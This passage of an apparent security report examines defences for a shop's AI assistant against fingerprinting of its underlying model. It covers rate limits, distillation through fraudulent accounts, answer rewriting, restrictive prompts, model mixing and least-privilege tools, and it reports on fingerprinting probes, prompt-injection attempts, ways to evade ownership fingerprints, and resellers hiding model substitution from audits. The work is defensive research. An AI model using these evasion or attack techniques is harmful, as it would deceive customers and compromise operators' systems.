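A token bucket gives the operator more control over such bursts. The "tokens" here are permits, unrelated to the pieces of text a model produces. Each user has a bucket that holds up to $B$ permits and gains $r$ new ones a minute. Every request uses one permit, and a user with an empty bucket has to wait. If the bucket starts full, the most requests a user can send in $t$ minutes is

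$$N(t) = B + rt$$

If the bucket holds 10 permits and gains 20 a minute, a user could send 10 requests at once and then one every three seconds, for a total of 30 in the first minute.

Servers usually answer a request over the limit with a standard error code, 429, and can include the number of seconds to wait. An attacker's script can wait that long and carry on, so a rate limit only delays the attacker unless the operator also caps the total number of requests.

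### What limits are meant to prevent

Rate limits are one of 15 measures in OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, an entry in its list of ten major risks for LLM applications. The entry is mostly about attacks that use large numbers of queries. Attackers may overload a service until it fails for other users, collect enough answers to train an imitation of the model, or run up the operator's bill, which OWASP calls "denial of wallet".

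The part of the OWASP entry closest to fingerprinting is its warning about side-channel attacks that extract a model's weights or architectural details. OWASP emphasises restricting the application's access to networks and internal services as a defence against these attacks.

MITRE connects rate limits with identifying the model. CIRCL's *mitre atlas course of action*, a copy of an earlier edition of MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, defines the measure as limiting both the total number and the rate of a user's queries. In the July 2026 edition, MITRE lists 16 techniques and variants that such limits can hinder, including inferring the model's family, refining an attack by repeated testing, and training a proxy model on which an attacker can practise. For the model's family, MITRE's one-sentence explanation is that limiting queries reduces an attacker's ability to infer it. That must be true of some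 limit, but the explanation doesn't specify one.

### How many queries identification takes

Pasquini and colleagues found that LLMmap's first three probes identified the right model among 42 about 90% of the time. Using all eight probes raised accuracy to 95.3%, after which it levelled off. An attacker facing a strict query limit could stop after three and lose only about five percentage points of accuracy. Pasquini and colleagues contrast LLMmap with a technique that uses 300 random queries and also needs the model's internal scores for possible next tokens, which applications rarely reveal.

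Kurian, Holland and Oesch (2025), in *Attacks & Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting*, looked for a better way to choose a small set of probes. They had a Llama model write 50 questions, then used reinforcement learning, a form of automated trial and error, to train a program to select from them. In each round, the program added one question at a time, and the researchers then trained LLMmap's classifier on the chosen questions and measured its accuracy. The program's score rose with accuracy and fell if it used too many questions. After about 7,000 rounds, it settled on a set of three.

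To test this set, Kurian and colleagues made 20 attempts to identify each of nine small open models. The chosen questions identified the model correctly in 169 of 180 attempts (93.89%), compared with 148 (82.22%) for three questions picked at random from the same pool. SmolLM2 accounted for eight of the 21 additional correct identifications, as the chosen questions identified it 13 times and the random ones five times. Without SmolLM2, the rates would be 97.5% and 89.4%.

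This test was much easier than LLMmap's. It had nine candidate models instead of 42, and the researchers varied only the sampling settings, without adding unfamiliar system prompts or retrieved documents. The result therefore doesn't show that the new questions are better than LLMmap's first three. Kurian and colleagues also report only one random baseline, and another random set of questions might have scored higher or lower. Still, the random questions' score is discouraging for an operator considering a rate limit, because an attacker with a reasonable pool of questions may not need to choose carefully among them.

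The table compares these results with those for CAPTA's multiple-choice questions and AdaptPrint's natural-sounding ones. The times assume a limit of 20 requests a minute with no bursts, so each request after the first has to wait three seconds.

| Method | Queries | Candidate models | Accuracy | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 3 | 42 | about 90% | 6 seconds |
| LLMmap | 8 | 42 | 95.3% | 21 seconds |
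| LLMmap with everyday prompts | 30 | 42 | about 90% | 87 seconds |
| Kurian and colleagues | 3 | 9 | 93.9% | 6 seconds |
| CAPTA | 5 | 25 | 91.7% | 12 seconds |
| CAPTA | 10 | 25 | 99.0% | 27 seconds |
| AdaptPrint | 2 | 27 | 56.0% to 65.7% | 3 seconds |
| AdaptPrint | 6 | 27 | 80.6% | 15 seconds |

The accuracies come from different tests, so comparing them doesn't show which method is best. The times are more comparable, and all are under a minute and a half. The limit might not slow the attacker at all. If the assistant takes five seconds to write each answer, an attacker who waits for each answer before sending the next query will stay below 20 requests a minute.

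LLMmap did much worse in later tests with newer models and longer system prompts, but a rate limit can't take credit for that.

To keep LLMmap below its 90% score, the shop would have to allow each customer no more than two messages. Someone returning shoes might need more than that to give an order number, explain the problem and choose between a refund and an exchange. Even then, an attacker who sent two probes a day would have all eight answers after four days, unless the shop changed its model first. A cap on tokens or spending would be no better at separating attackers from customers, because many probes are only a sentence or two long.

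The shop could make messages that the off-topic filter flags use up the allowance faster. For example, each customer could have 50 permits a day, with an ordinary message using one and a flagged message using ten. In the AdaptPrint study, this kind of filter flagged 92% of LLMmap's probes, so an attacker would typically run out after five or six. This is gentler than blocking every flagged message, since an honest customer could stray off topic a few times. But the attacker would still get the three answers needed for 90% accuracy, and AdaptPrint's questions would nearly always count as ordinary messages.

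### Spreading queries over many accounts

An attacker who doesn't want to wait can use more accounts. Thirty everyday prompts split over ten accounts are three each. If an attack needs $N$ queries within $D$ days, and each account can send $L$ a day, the number of accounts it takes is

$$a = \frac{N}{L \times D}$$

rounded up. With a limit of 50 messages a day, one account can send either the eight probes or the 30 everyday prompts in a single day. Spreading them out would only make them harder to notice.

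The best evidence that attackers can spread queries across many accounts comes from companies whose models others have tried to copy through distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of roughly 670 per account.

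According to Anthropic, the developers reached Claude through services that resell access. These services spread requests over large networks of accounts, both on Anthropic's interface and on other companies' cloud platforms. They replaced any account that Anthropic banned. One network included more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and its traffic mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. The accounts linked to DeepSeek showed identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, which suggested that someone was balancing the load between them.

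A later campaign shows how little traffic each account can send. 台灣產經新聞網's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a complaint to two US senators in which Anthropic alleged that people linked to Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June 2026. That is about 26 exchanges per account per day over 45 days, and someone who uses Claude at work could easily send more. The average probably combines some very busy accounts with many idle ones, but a limit low enough to stop the typical account would also have stopped many paying customers.

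These are Anthropic's accusations against its competitors, and the company used the February announcement to argue for restrictions on chip exports. The US government has since made similar claims. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, describes developers who spread requests over several providers so that no single provider sees the whole campaign, and who use software that automatically switches to another route if one blocks the requests.

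Providers have had some success against copying by looking at patterns in queries as well as the number of queries. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning. Google's systems recognised the campaign in real time. Anthropic looks for many variations of one prompt arriving from hundreds of coordinated accounts, and the US agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) gives early evidence that new methods have reduced the data copiers collect by around 90 to 99%.

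The same success is unlikely against fingerprinting, because the warning signs are repetition and heavy use, and an attacker who sends eight different questions shows neither. None of these companies or agencies describes anyone spreading fingerprinting probes over many accounts, and an attacker who needs so few queries has little reason to do so.

Operators can also make accounts harder to obtain. MITRE recommends verifying identities before giving new accounts access to an AI service, and Anthropic has tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which fraudsters used most. The shop could open its assistant only to people who have placed an order. An attacker would then have to place ten orders to get ten accounts, but could still send all eight probes from one account. Customers also couldn't ask the assistant for advice before their first purchase.

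### Where limits make a difference

Rate limits are more useful against attacks that need hundreds or thousands of requests, although the operator has to choose the right period. The busier of the two addresses in the Ollama campaign that GreyNoise reported made 49,955 sessions in eleven days, an average of about 3.2 a minute, which a limit of 20 a minute would allow. But the sessions may have come in bursts. If the scanner had run for only one hour a day, it would have averaged about 76 sessions a minute during that hour, and the same limit would have refused most of them. Each session may also have contained more than one request.

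A daily cap works regardless of how the sessions are spaced. The address averaged about 4,540 sessions a day, so a cap of 1,000 would have refused more than three-quarters of them. GreyNoise also recommends limiting whole networks that appear often in attack traffic, which would stop a scanner from resetting its count by switching to another address on the same network. Few customers connect from a hosting company's servers, but some use privacy services that send their traffic through them, so the shop might prefer a low limit to a ban.

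A limit can also slow down an attacker who is refining an attack on the live application. In the public competition on hijacking agents, participants needed about 200 attempts for each success against the most robust model. If each attempt took one message, 200 attempts would take ten minutes at 20 messages a minute, but four days under a cap of 50 a day. The delay gives the operator more time to notice the attack, though an attacker with four accounts would need only one day.

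Strict limits also make it harder to copy a model, even if they can't prevent it. The Alibaba campaign would have needed at least 12,800 accounts at a limit of 50 messages a day, and at least 64,000 at ten a day. Copying is less of a threat to the operator of an ordinary assistant than to the company that developed the model, unless the operator has paid for special training that a competitor would want to copy.

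Theft of computing time is perhaps the clearest case for a rate limit. In one of the break-ins described earlier, attackers made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours. A cap of 20 calls a minute on the stolen credentials would have allowed at most 9,600, less than 2% as many. The limit must apply to the key or gateway the attackers use. A limit in the shop's chat window would not affect them, because they don't use it.

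A limit per minute is not enough, because a program that stays just below 20 requests a minute can still send almost 28,800 in a day. MITRE's *Excessive Queries* describes attackers who raise costs by sending large numbers of normal requests, taking advantage of rate limits, pay-per-use billing and systems that add capacity automatically. A daily spending cap limits the loss, but once the attacker uses it up, the assistant stops working for customers too. OWASP recommends designing systems to keep some functions running under heavy load. The shop could, for example, fall back on a fixed page of answers about returns and delivery.

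### How a strict limit makes identification more valuable

A strict limit on the live application also gives attackers more reason to find out which model it runs. With 20 requests a minute and no daily cap, an attacker could make 200 attempts in ten minutes, so fingerprinting the model first would save little time. With a cap of ten messages a day, those 200 attempts would take 20 days on one account. The eight fingerprinting probes would still fit into the first day, and the attacker could then practise on another copy of the model and return with a finished attack.

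Pasquini and colleagues mention possible rate limits on the application as one reason for an attacker to prepare elsewhere. But this is not a good reason to loosen the limit, since an attacker who can make unlimited attempts on the live application doesn't need to identify the model at all. Preparation elsewhere also doesn't guarantee success on the first try. In the experiments by Hofer and colleagues, attacks prepared with direct access to GPT-5 worked only about 5% of the time. Suppose an attacker faces similar odds against the shop, and each attempt takes one message and has an independent chance of success. Under a cap of 50 messages a day, the attacker would have 42 left after the eight probes, and the chance that at least one worked would be

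$$1 - 0.95^{42} \approx 88\%$$

A cap of ten would leave only two attempts that day, and the chance would fall to about 10%. The real chances could be lower, because a filter that stops one attempt may stop similar ones for the same reason. They could be much higher if the shop uses a weaker model than GPT-5 or the attacker has several accounts.

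## Hiding or disguising the model's identity

Even with a strict rate limit, the shop's assistant will answer at least a few of an attacker's questions, but the operator can try to change what those answers reveal. It can replace the most revealing answers, have a second model rewrite all of them, change the system prompt, or use several models instead of one. Each of these methods has made at least one fingerprinting tool less accurate in tests. But most of the tests used tools trained on undisguised answers, and an attacker who expects a disguise can train a tool on disguised ones. None of these methods hides the timing of encrypted traffic. The operator would need padding or batching for that.

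### Replacing the most revealing answers

Pasquini and colleagues tested a defence against LLMmap, assuming that the operator knows which kinds of probe the tool uses. They scanned the application's answers for any mention of the model's name or developer, and for stock refusal phrases such as "I cannot provide". Blocking LLMmap's eight exact questions would achieve little, since an attacker can paraphrase them. When the scan found a match, the application replaced the answer. In one version of the defence, the replacement was always "I cannot answer that." In the other, a model picked at random from the study's pool answered the question.

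Replying with a fixed sentence or with a randomly chosen model's answer cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than half. The other model's answer worked better because it provides evidence for the wrong model, while a fixed sentence only removes evidence.

The researchers then acted as attackers and replaced the identity questions and harmful requests with other kinds of probe. Accuracy returned to roughly its original level. The operator could extend the scan to those probes, but some are mildly controversial questions, and blocking every answer to them would make the assistant less useful to everyone.

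Even the basic scan can go wrong. If the shop rents a model from Google and a customer asks whether it accepts Google Pay, the scan would find the developer's name in a good answer and replace it. Random replacement has a more serious problem, because a refusal often means that someone has asked for something harmful, and the application would then pass the request to another model, which might comply.

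A fixed refusal is much safer, and customers lose little if the model was going to refuse anyway. The shop could reasonably standardise its refusals and remove statements such as "I am Gemini". That would hinder someone running LLMmap with its standard probes, but not someone willing to change them.

### Rewriting every answer

An operator can rewrite every answer instead of guessing which ones are revealing. Kurian and colleagues tried this with the nine small open models from their work on choosing probes. Without the defence, LLMmap identified eight of the models in all 20 attempts each, and the ninth, SmolLM2, in 18. They then passed each model's answers to another of the nine, picked at random, with instructions to disguise the source and keep the meaning. LLMmap's accuracy fell to between 5% and 45%, depending on the model.

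Average identification accuracy ranged from 24.4% to 47.4% across seven versions of the instructions. Random guessing among nine models would be right 11% of the time, so even the most effective version only partly hid the model's identity.

To check whether the meaning survived, Kurian and colleagues compared the original and rewritten answers by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between their embedding vectors $a$ and $b$:

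$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

A score of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are at right angles. The averages were high, between 0.944 and 0.968, but this is weak evidence of quality because embeddings capture the subject of a text better than its details. "You can return shoes within 30 days" and "You can return shoes within 60 days" would probably get very similar vectors, even though a customer who relied on the wrong one could lose a refund. The average can also be high when a few of the rewrites are bad, as long as most are good.

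The paper gives no baseline for the similarity score, such as the similarity between two models' independent answers to the same question. If such answers typically scored 0.9, a score of 0.95 would be much less impressive. Kurian and colleagues ranked the seven sets of instructions by weighting similarity and evasion equally, but similarity varied by only 0.024 across the sets while identification varied by 0.23, so the ranking mostly reflects evasion.

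One set of instructions had the rewriting model replace identifying details with "plausible, misleading alternatives". A shop could not risk having delivery dates or product names changed this way. The researchers also tried adding a third model to judge the rewritten answers, but it scored inconsistently, slowed the system and added little to the similarity score.

The obvious response for an attacker is to retrain LLMmap on the rewritten answers, but Kurian and colleagues do not report trying this. Sun and colleagues' retrained classifiers reached 91.4% on paraphrased text, but their task was easier in some ways because they used a single rewriting model and had to distinguish five large models from different companies. Kurian's rewriter kept changing, and three of the nine models were versions of Mistral 7B. A retrained attacker would probably recover much of the lost accuracy, but we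 can't tell how much from these experiments.

Repeating the test might be enough to identify the model, even without retraining. Kurian and colleagues warn that a pattern may emerge over many runs of a fingerprinting tool. With the best instructions, LLMmap named the true model in 24.4% of trials and the rewriting model in 17.2%. There were eight possible rewriters, so each would receive only about 2% of the guesses on average. In 20 runs, an attacker would expect about five correct identifications, and the true model would be the most common result unless LLMmap often mistook it for one particular other model. At eight probes per run, this would take 160 messages, or four days under a cap of 50 a day.

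Using the same rewriter every time would make more of the wrong guesses fall on one model, which might mislead this attacker for longer. But it would also make it easier for the attacker to retrain, because there would be only one rewriting style to learn.

Every rewritten answer needs a second model call. Customers also wait longer, because the rewriter can't start until it has at least a sentence or two. Kurian and colleagues suggest that a smaller specialised model might rewrite the answers more cheaply.

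### A restrictive system prompt

The operator can also change how the model itself writes, which needs no extra model. *From Lab to Wild* (Siposova, 2026) reports a test by the security company Lasso on three agent applications: an email assistant, a research assistant, and a customer-service chatbot that could look up orders and process refunds, much like the shop's assistant. Each application ran 13 models in turn, which gave 39 runs per setting.

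Siposova used the open-set version of LLMmap, with a database of about 52 models. In the bare setting, LLMmap queried each model with no system prompt or tools. The ordinary setting added the application's usual prompt and tools. The restrictive prompt required the model to refuse to identify itself, follow a rigid output format and call a tool on every turn. Another prompt required it to reply only in German.

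| Setting | Exact model identified | At least the family or developer identified | Exact model among the top five guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 61.5% | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Ordinary agent | 51.3% | 87.2% | 76.9% |
| German only | 38.5% | 59.0% | 61.5% |
| Restrictive prompt | 17.9% | 48.7% | 35.9% |

The drop from the bare model to the ordinary agent was only four runs, which could easily be chance. The drop under the restrictive prompt was much too large to be chance. But 17.9% is only seven of 39 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 33%, if we treat the runs as independent. LLMmap still found at least the family or developer in almost half of the runs, which might be enough to help an attacker choose a jailbreak.

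The restrictive prompt also made it harder to tell correct guesses from wrong ones. LLMmap reports the distance between the target and its closest match, and the gap between the closest match and the runner-up. For bare models and ordinary agents, correct guesses had smaller distances and larger gaps than wrong ones. Under the restrictive prompt, neither measure distinguished the two, though with only seven correct guesses, the test could have missed a moderate difference. An attacker could also check a guess by other means, such as a second fingerprinting tool.

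Some of LLMmap's poor performance was unrelated to agents, because it identified only 61.5% of the bare models, compared with 91% in the original paper's open-set test on familiar models. Siposova describes the original scores as measurements on "raw model APIs", but Pasquini and colleagues had included system prompts, retrieval and chain-of-thought templates. So something else must have differed, perhaps the single provider that served all 13 models. The models were also old, all dating from 2024 or earlier, and nearly half were versions of Llama.

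The most important untested case is an attacker who prepares for restrictive prompts. According to Siposova, adding a model to LLMmap's database takes about 100 probes and no specialised hardware. An attacker could write several restrictive prompts and collect signatures under each, or collect signatures in German for a German shop. Such preparation worked for Sun and colleagues against style instructions, and AdaptPrint still worked with long system prompts that were new to it. The 17.9% figure is therefore a fair estimate for an unprepared attacker using this tool, but it is probably too optimistic for an operator to rely on.

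The study didn't measure how well the restricted assistants served their users. A model that has to call a tool on every turn, for example, would look something up even when a customer only says "thanks". Because the restrictive prompt combined three instructions, we can't tell which of them was responsible for the result. That matters because customers would hardly notice a refusal to name the model, but they might notice the rigid format.

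Lasso sells security for AI applications, so it benefits when companies worry about reconnaissance. However, it mainly advises operators to improve their system prompts, which they can do without buying anything. Siposova also argues that output filters can't remove the signal because it is already in the model's response before the filter acts. That is hard to reconcile with the experiments by Pasquini and Kurian, where changing answers before the attacker saw them considerably lowered the attacker's accuracy. Siposova's other objection, that an attacker can switch methods, is much stronger.

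### Mixing and rotating models

LLMmap assumes that the answers to its eight probes all come from the same model. If the shop sent a random 30% of messages to a second model, all eight probes would reach the main model only about 6% of the time ($0.7^8$). An attacker can respond by asking one question many times and looking for two patterns in the answers.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, built an audit called IRIS that works roughly this way. They designed it for customers who suspect that a reseller is sending some of their requests to a cheaper model. IRIS repeatedly asks for random numbers or coin flips. If $P$ is the distribution of answers from the advertised model, $R$ is the distribution from the substitute, and $\epsilon$ is the share of requests that go to the substitute, the customer sees the mixture

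$$Q_\epsilon = (1-\epsilon)P + \epsilon R$$

IRIS counts the answers that would be unusual for the advertised model. Suppose the substitute gives such an answer half the time and the advertised model almost never does. Each query then has a probability of $0.5\epsilon$ of exposing the substitute, and the number of queries needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one unusual answer is

$$m = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 0.5\epsilon)}$$

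This comes to 19 queries if the substitute handles 30% of requests and 59 if it handles 10%. Sending fewer requests to the substitute makes it harder to find but leaves more of the main model's answers for the attacker to study.

In tests on commercial models, IRIS detected a substitute with a 30% share 85% of the time on average, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. When it had samples from the substitute, it estimated the share to within 0.04. The 85% average covers only pairs of models whose random answers differed enough. IRIS also starts with the name of the advertised model, while someone probing the shop would have to identify two unknown models at once, a harder task that the IRIS experiments don't test.

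Switching models partway through a conversation has a stranger effect. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, found that a model continuing a conversation begins to write like the model that started it. In the main experiment, one model answered the first four turns and another took over from the fifth. A classifier then judged whether the fifth reply came from the original model. The table shows how often it detected the substitute when the original model was Claude Sonnet 5.5:

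| Substitute | In its own conversation | After taking over from Sonnet | After taking over, with a retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87% | 54% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 97% | 72% | 83% |
| MiniMax M3 | 97% | 55% | 55% |

Retraining on conversations in which one model had replaced another helped most with DeepSeek, which was in the training data, and did not help with MiniMax, which was absent from it. The effect also depended on the original model. When DeepSeek replaced GPT-6.1 Sol, detection fell only from 98% to 92%.

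The new model seems to imitate the style of the earlier turns instead of copying their words. When Tian replaced those turns with versions in a third model's style, the new model's replies became more like the third model's. Some of the effect remained six turns after the switch.

An operator might disguise its model by placing text in another model's style earlier in the conversation. Tian didn't test this as a defence, and the experiments suggest that an attacker could easily get around it. Asking for random numbers identified every substitute model, even after a switch, because the borrowed style did not carry over to the numbers. Some models' style may also be hard to influence. Sol's style hardly changed when it took over conversations that other models had started.

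Mixing models may not protect the application even if it confuses fingerprinting. One attack that researchers moved between models worked 58.6% of the time on one and 5.55% on another. If an application split its traffic equally between those two models, the attack would work about 32% of the time, and the attacker could keep trying. Adding a second model also gives the attacker another set of weaknesses to exploit. If the added model is the weaker of the two, the application may end up less secure than before.

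None of these studies directly tests rotation over time, where the shop switches to a different model each week. Rotation would make an old identification unreliable, so an attacker would have to probe again before each attack, but that takes only a few messages. After every change, the shop would have to check that the new model still handled refunds correctly, kept the right tone and used its tools properly.

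### Training one model to imitate another

An operator that holds a model's weights can also train it to answer like a different model. In *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) studied this as a way for dishonest providers to pass off small models as larger ones. Their method, GhostPrint, made LLMmap misidentify a small model as a larger model from the same family in 76% to 95% of tests, compared with 4% to 12% without the extra training. The small models' scores on general benchmarks barely changed, so the training made them answer like the larger models without making them as capable.

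An attacker would still learn the family of the shop's model, because the disguise made the small model resemble a sibling in the same family. When the researchers tried to imitate a model from a different family, the imitation fooled LLMmap in at most 6% of tests. The disguise also works mainly against the fingerprinting methods used in training. Models trained against two other methods, but not LLMmap, fooled LLMmap 0% to 20% of the time, so an attacker could get around the disguise by choosing a method the operator hadn't prepared for.

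As a comparison, the same paper tested rewriting the answers, which made LLMmap mistake a small model for a larger one from the same family in 0% to 40% of tests, and never for a model from another family. Making a model look like a specific other model is evidently harder than making it hard to recognise.

### Why ownership fingerprints are easier to defeat

Research on proving ownership may offer the shop more hope. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, attacked ten methods that model owners can use to recognise unauthorised copies. The attacks let the company running a copy evade every check for eight of the methods, and 94% and 65% of checks for the other two. The copies generally remained useful, and in one case the company escaped detection completely while losing less than 5% of the model's benchmark performance.

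Most of these methods check whether a service gives the expected answer to a secret question. The company running the copy doesn't know the questions, but a model that has memorised a secret answer tends to assign it an unusually high probability. The company can therefore suppress the most likely words whenever their probability is suspiciously high. Other methods use questions that look like random characters, which the company can refuse to answer.

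The ten methods did not include classifiers like LLMmap, which Nasery and colleagues discuss separately. Hiding from LLMmap is a different problem. An owner has to choose the secret answers in advance, and the check fails if the service withholds them, but someone fingerprinting the shop's assistant doesn't need any particular answer and can use new questions each time. The companies in Nasery's experiments also had the model's weights and could change the probability of each word, while a shop that rents its model usually receives only finished text.

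Not all ownership tests rely on exact answers. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Lines*, developed ZeroPrint, which measures how a model's answers change when the question changes slightly. ZeroPrint swaps a few words in a programming task for words with similar meanings, converts the questions and answers to vectors, and estimates a matrix $J$ such that

$$\Delta y \approx J\,\Delta x$$

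where $\Delta x$ is the change in the question and $\Delta y$ is the change in the answer. The matrix serves as the model's fingerprint.

Shao and colleagues then tried to disrupt ZeroPrint. In one test, a small model paraphrased each question before it reached the target. In another, they added random noise to the scores the target uses to choose its next token. The fingerprint's similarity to the original stayed between 0.865 and 0.913. ZeroPrint tolerates random noise partly because it sends each question 20 times and averages the answers.

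This is limited evidence that a disguise wouldn't work for the shop. Shao and colleagues paraphrased the questions, while Kurian and colleagues rewrote the answers. A fingerprint that stays similar to the original may also resemble those of other models. On a broader set of 149 models, ZeroPrint's overall score for separating related models from unrelated ones was 0.720, where chance would give 0.5. It needed 200 queries, which would take four days under a cap of 50 a day.

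Stronger noise might work better, but users would notice it. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) considers noise as a way to hide the software and hardware that run a model. To work, the noise would have to change answers that would otherwise be consistent. For example, an assistant might randomly change its answer about whether a customer could return a pair of shoes, which would make it hard to trust.

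### The conflict with checking what a provider sells

Customers use many of the same fingerprinting techniques as attackers to check which model they are buying, so disguising a model can thwart customers as well as attackers. The IRIS paper cites measurements of unofficial resellers in which about 45.8% of endpoints failed a fingerprint check. One service that claimed to offer GPT-5 appeared to be running GLM-4-9B, a much smaller model. Bruckner could check a model's identity with roughly a hundred one-word queries at an error rate below 11%. If resellers could reliably disguise their models, customers would lose one of the few checks they can make without the seller's help.

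Tian trained a simple classifier that recognised 98% of probes of several common kinds while wrongly flagging 1% of real users' requests. An honest operator such as the shop could use it to give probes a fixed reply, and a dishonest reseller could use it to send probes to the genuine model and everything else to a cheap one. Probes that ask the model to fill in obscure facts were much harder to recognise. The classifier missed all of these until it had been given an example, and still missed 60% afterwards.

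A reseller can also serve the genuine model at the start of a conversation and switch to a cheaper one later, which a customer who checks only new conversations would miss. Most of the savings come from the later turns, because the customer's software resends the whole conversation with every message. In Tian's eight-turn conversations, switching after the fourth turn saved 52% to 61% of the cost.

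Checking a model's identity later in the conversation can produce false accusations. When Tian's test used random-number questions and reference answers from new conversations, it wrongly flagged the genuine Sonnet in 28% of long conversations and the genuine Gemma-3-27B in all of them, because the earlier conversation had changed their answers. When asked for a random digit, Gemma usually chose 3 in a new conversation but 7 in a long one.

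Tian's solution, called LINEUP, compares the reseller's reply with replies from the official model to exactly the same conversation. Suppose the customer gets four official replies and ranks all five by how much they resemble the advertised model's usual writing. If the reseller is honest, its reply has a one in five chance of coming last. The chance that it comes last on four turns in a row is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{5}\right)^4 = \tfrac{1}{625}$$

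LINEUP combines the ranks from several turns, so it can flag a conversation even if the replies don't rank last every time. After four turns, it detected 81% of the conversations with substitutes and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the honest ones. The 16 official replies cost about $0.45 for Sonnet. Occasional substitution was harder to detect. In tests with open models where the reseller replaced a quarter of the replies, LINEUP detected only about 35% of cases after eight turns.

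This test is useful to customers because they know which model they are supposed to be getting. An attacker could also use it by repeating the comparison for every plausible model, which would cost about $12 for 27 candidates at Sonnet's price. AdaptPrint already makes a similar comparison. An operator can't easily block such comparisons without also blocking honest audits, because both consist of ordinary conversation.

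Trusted hardware could reduce the conflict. It can produce a signed record of the program it is running, so a provider could prove to a customer which model it uses without making its answers recognisable to everyone else. According to the IRIS paper, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) recommends trusted hardware as a fallback when a provider substitutes models too rarely for output tests to work. However, the provider has to agree to use it, and a dishonest reseller has little reason to do so.

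The shop wants its model to be hard for outsiders to identify, but it also wants to know that its provider is delivering the model it pays for. It can do both by applying any disguise on its own servers, so that its staff can test the provider's original answers while customers see only the edited ones. Someone shopping for shoes has not paid for a particular model and loses little if the assistant won't name it. But a reseller that advertises a model by name and then disguises what it delivers takes away its customers' means of checking the claim.

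## Limiting what an attacker can do after identifying the model

Hiding which model runs the shop's assistant protects the shop only until an attacker identifies the model. Suppose an attacker has done so, and the assistant can read orders and issue refunds. By practising on another copy of the model, the attacker has found a message that makes the model follow any instructions the message contains. The damage then depends on what the assistant can do and on what checks its actions.

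### What defence in depth requires

The shop can test whether it has defence in depth by picking one harm, such as a refund to a stranger's bank card, and assuming that each control fails, one at a time. The remaining controls should still prevent the harm in every case.

Whether controls fail for different reasons matters more than how many there are. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes defence in depth as combining independent mechanisms. Three filters that all look for hostile prompts may let the same message through. A filter, a login check and a cap on refunds are much less likely to fail together, because wording that gets past the filter doesn't affect the other two.

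Secrecy can be one of the controls, as David Lindner of Contrast Security recommends, but the others should not depend on it. This follows from Kerckhoffs's principle, which the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out for military ciphers in 1883. Under this principle, a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A model's identity would make a poor key because a key should be hard to guess and easy to replace. Choosing among the 238 models in the OpenRouter survey takes less than 8 bits of information, while a modern encryption key commonly has 128 or more. The shop also can't switch models without testing its assistant again.

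*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to AI agents. It assumes that the attacker knows which model the agent uses, its system prompt and its tool descriptions. An operator can check whether any control would still work under that assumption.

### Access to servers and customer accounts

Knowing which model a server runs doesn't help an attacker get past a password check. Zenity Labs recommends connecting model servers only to a private network and placing them behind a reverse proxy, a server that checks each visitor's credentials before passing the request on. It also warns against default keys, because one of the scanners it recorded tried several. These measures stop outsiders from reading the model list or choosing the server as a source of free computing time. They don't help if an attacker has stolen a valid key,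 and they don't protect the public assistant, which has to accept messages from strangers.

The shop needs to control the assistant's access to each customer's data. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) discuss a furniture retailer's chatbot that can file returns and cancel orders. They suggest asking customers for their credentials when the chatbot tries to do either, or preventing it from accessing any other customer's data during the session.

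The second approach works only if ordinary software enforces it. If the model fills in the customer number when it looks up an order, an attacker can get it to fill in somebody else's. The order database can prevent this by taking the number from the customer's login, so that the model can retrieve only that customer's orders.

Patching protects against an attacker who has learned the version of the serving software and looked up its flaws. This threat is realistic, because GreyNoise had already seen the busiest Ollama scanners exploit known flaws. Updates don't protect against flaws that nobody has reported.

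There is no equivalent patch for a model's tendency to follow hostile instructions. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Cisco tries to compensate by updating its filters quickly. When analysts learn of a new attack, they write a text pattern that a filter can match immediately, then use the attack to train a more general detector. This helps against published jailbreaks, which an attacker might look up after identifying the model, but much less against one the attacker developed in private. Swanda and colleagues say that no known method stops every new attack and that, to their knowledge, attackers can bypass every current detector under some conditions.

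### Taking away tools the task does not need

Least privilege on tools, which Noah Stone described to Mello as "the highest-value control", is meant to limit the damage even when the attacker controls the model completely. Whether the attacker knows which model it is therefore makes little difference.

*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) measured how much restricting an agent's tools reduces successful attacks. It used AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents tasks in simulated workplaces and plants an attacker's instructions in the data they read. The agents ran on seL4, a small operating-system kernel with machine-checked security proofs, which controlled the tools each agent could call. With every tool available, 48% of attacks in the banking and messaging tests succeeded. When the kernel allowed only the tools each task needed, 7% succeeded. The model still saw the full list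 of tools, and the kernel refused all 2,095 forbidden calls it tried to make.

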